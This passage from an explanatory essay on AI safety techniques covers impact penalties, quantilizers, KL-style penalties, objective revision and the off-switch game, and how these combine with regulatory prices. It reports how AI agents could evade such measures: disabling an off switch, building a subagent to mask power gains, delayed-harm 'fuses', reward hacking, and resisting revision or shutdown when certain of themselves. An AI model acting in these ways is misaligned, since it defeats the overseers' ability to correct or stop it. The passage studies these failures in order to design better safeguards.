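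This makes the method attractive for preventing catastrophes that require a system to gain power. In one of the small grid worlds that Turner and colleagues used, the agent could disable its own off switch to finish its task, and the penalty stopped it. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried a version in larger worlds with patterns that grow and change. With a single randomly generated extra goal, the agent still did its task and avoided many side effects, though it performed modestly worse. Even these larger worlds are far simpler than a company's computer network.

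These rules have several known failures. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that an agent could build a second agent to do the work and then limit its own abilities, so that its own power appears unchanged. An agent could also light a long fuse. While it can still put the fuse out, it has lost no options, and letting the fuse burn after that counts as doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues address this by simulating what would happen if the agent stopped acting, which works only if the agent can predict the explosion.

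Both methods treat doing nothing as safe, which is reasonable for a robot carrying boxes but not for a system already driving a car or running an electricity grid. They can also penalise good changes. Curing a disease changes what many people can do, so a penalty strong enough to prevent every large disaster may also prevent the cure. Applying such a penalty to a company would be harder, because nobody could calculate how well the company could achieve a range of arbitrary goals.

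### Limiting the search

A designer can also keep a flawed objective but make the system pursue it less thoroughly. *Quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) proposes starting with ordinary behaviour, such as a model of what a human worker would do. The system ranks possible actions by its objective and picks at random from the best fraction *q* of that behaviour. With *q* at 1%, it picks from the best 1% of what the worker might do.

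The method comes with a guarantee that covers unlisted harms:

expected harm ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from ordinary behaviour

Keeping only the top 1% of actions makes any action at most 100 times more likely, so it raises the chance of any harm by at most a factor of 100, whether or not someone thought of that harm. If an ordinary worker would cause a disaster once in a million decisions, the system would cause one at most once in 10,000.

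The guarantee weakens when a system makes many decisions. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, a system that makes 10,000 independent decisions has a 63% chance of causing at least one. The guarantee is also least useful for the tasks where people most want help. If only one in a billion ordinary plans would cure a disease, *q* has to be about one in a billion to find such a plan reliably, and the limit on harm becomes a billion times the ordinary level.

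The penalty that keeps a language model close to its earlier behaviour works in a similar way. Its usual form compares the probabilities that the earlier and current models give to each answer. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this form can fail if the errors in the reward are occasionally enormous. A model can then earn a very high reward from a few greatly overrated answers, while staying close to its earlier behaviour on average and becoming no more useful. The reward models they tested didn't seem to have errors of this kind, but the researchers warn that future ones might.

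Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, compared the usual penalty with one that measures how far a system departs from the situations its earlier version reached. The new penalty grows much faster when the system enters situations that were previously very rare. It reduced reward hacking more than the usual penalty did in four settings, including simulated traffic control and a simulated pandemic. Like quantilizers, it can help with a harm nobody named, provided the earlier system seldom caused it.

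All these methods therefore depend on having safe behaviour to start from. Human behaviour is a reasonable choice for office work, because people have done a great deal of it without causing a catastrophe. It offers less assurance for tasks that no human has attempted. The limit applies before the system acts, so the guarantee doesn't depend on anyone reacting quickly or shutting the system down. A system that copies people may still occasionally resist being switched off, as people would.

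### Revising the objective in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other suggestion is to let the system optimise an incomplete objective for a while, then change the objective before the neglected attributes fall too far. Suppose the robot raises revenue and engagement by one unit a day on the website whose attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7. The changes help for four days and do damage after that. A designer who checks every day can add diversity and well-being to the objective in time, but one who checks once a week will find both at zero. Daily checks would also be too late if the robot worked ten times as fast.

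The designer has to notice what is falling, and the damage has to be reversible, as with any list that someone updates after harm has occurred. Governments revise their lists of banned drugs this way, and the drugs agency's counts suggest that chemists usually keep up.

The system also has to accept the revision. If it expects a new objective to lower its score on the current one, it has a reason to prevent the change. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, show how uncertainty can remove this reason. Suppose a system thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth $10 to people and a 40% chance of costing them $20. Going ahead is worth −$2 on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. Letting a well-informed person decide is worth $6 on average, because the person will stop the plan only if it is bad. But this advantage disappears if the system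 is certain it is right, and a system that thinks the person makes mistakes may prefer to go ahead without asking.

### Adding these rules to a price

A catch-all clause combines most easily with prices because it can charge an agent for the damage it does, as a price would. In the three-method example, B earns $20 more than the harmless C and does $400 of unlisted harm. If a clause lets a court charge the full $400 afterwards, the agent prefers C when it expects to be caught more than one time in 20. If the agent can pay only $100, it prefers C when it expects to be caught more than one time in five. So even a badly enforced clause can fill a large gap in the list for harms that an agent could mostly pay for.

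Approval suits the opposite case, where nobody could pay for the damage or undo it. A government could charge for leaked data or bad advice from an AI model while requiring approval to train a much stronger one. The charges should continue after approval, because an examiner can't observe how carefully a company will behave every day. Without them, the company would have little reason to look for faults that the examiner missed.

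Limiting the search makes a price safer to use. Suppose ordinary workers would choose B once in 10,000 cases, and a quantilizer picks from the best 1% of their choices. The chance of B is then at most 1%, below the 2.6% at which charging for A stops being worthwhile. If the charge moves the agent from A to C in all other cases, the average gain is at least $6.20.

A penalty on change is already a price, and its rate, λ, is just as hard to set. If λ is too low, a system with enough to gain will accept the penalty and go ahead, and if it is too high, the system will do nothing. But in training, the penalty can supplement a list of charges with little extra effort. The designer could set a low rate for ordinary changes and a very high one for gains in power that the task doesn't need.

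Prices can also help with revision, because a charge gives the regulator a record of how much each listed harm fell and what the company spent to reduce it. When a harm disappears suddenly and at almost no cost, the company may have found a clever filter, or it may have found method B, and an inspector can check which before the next review is due.
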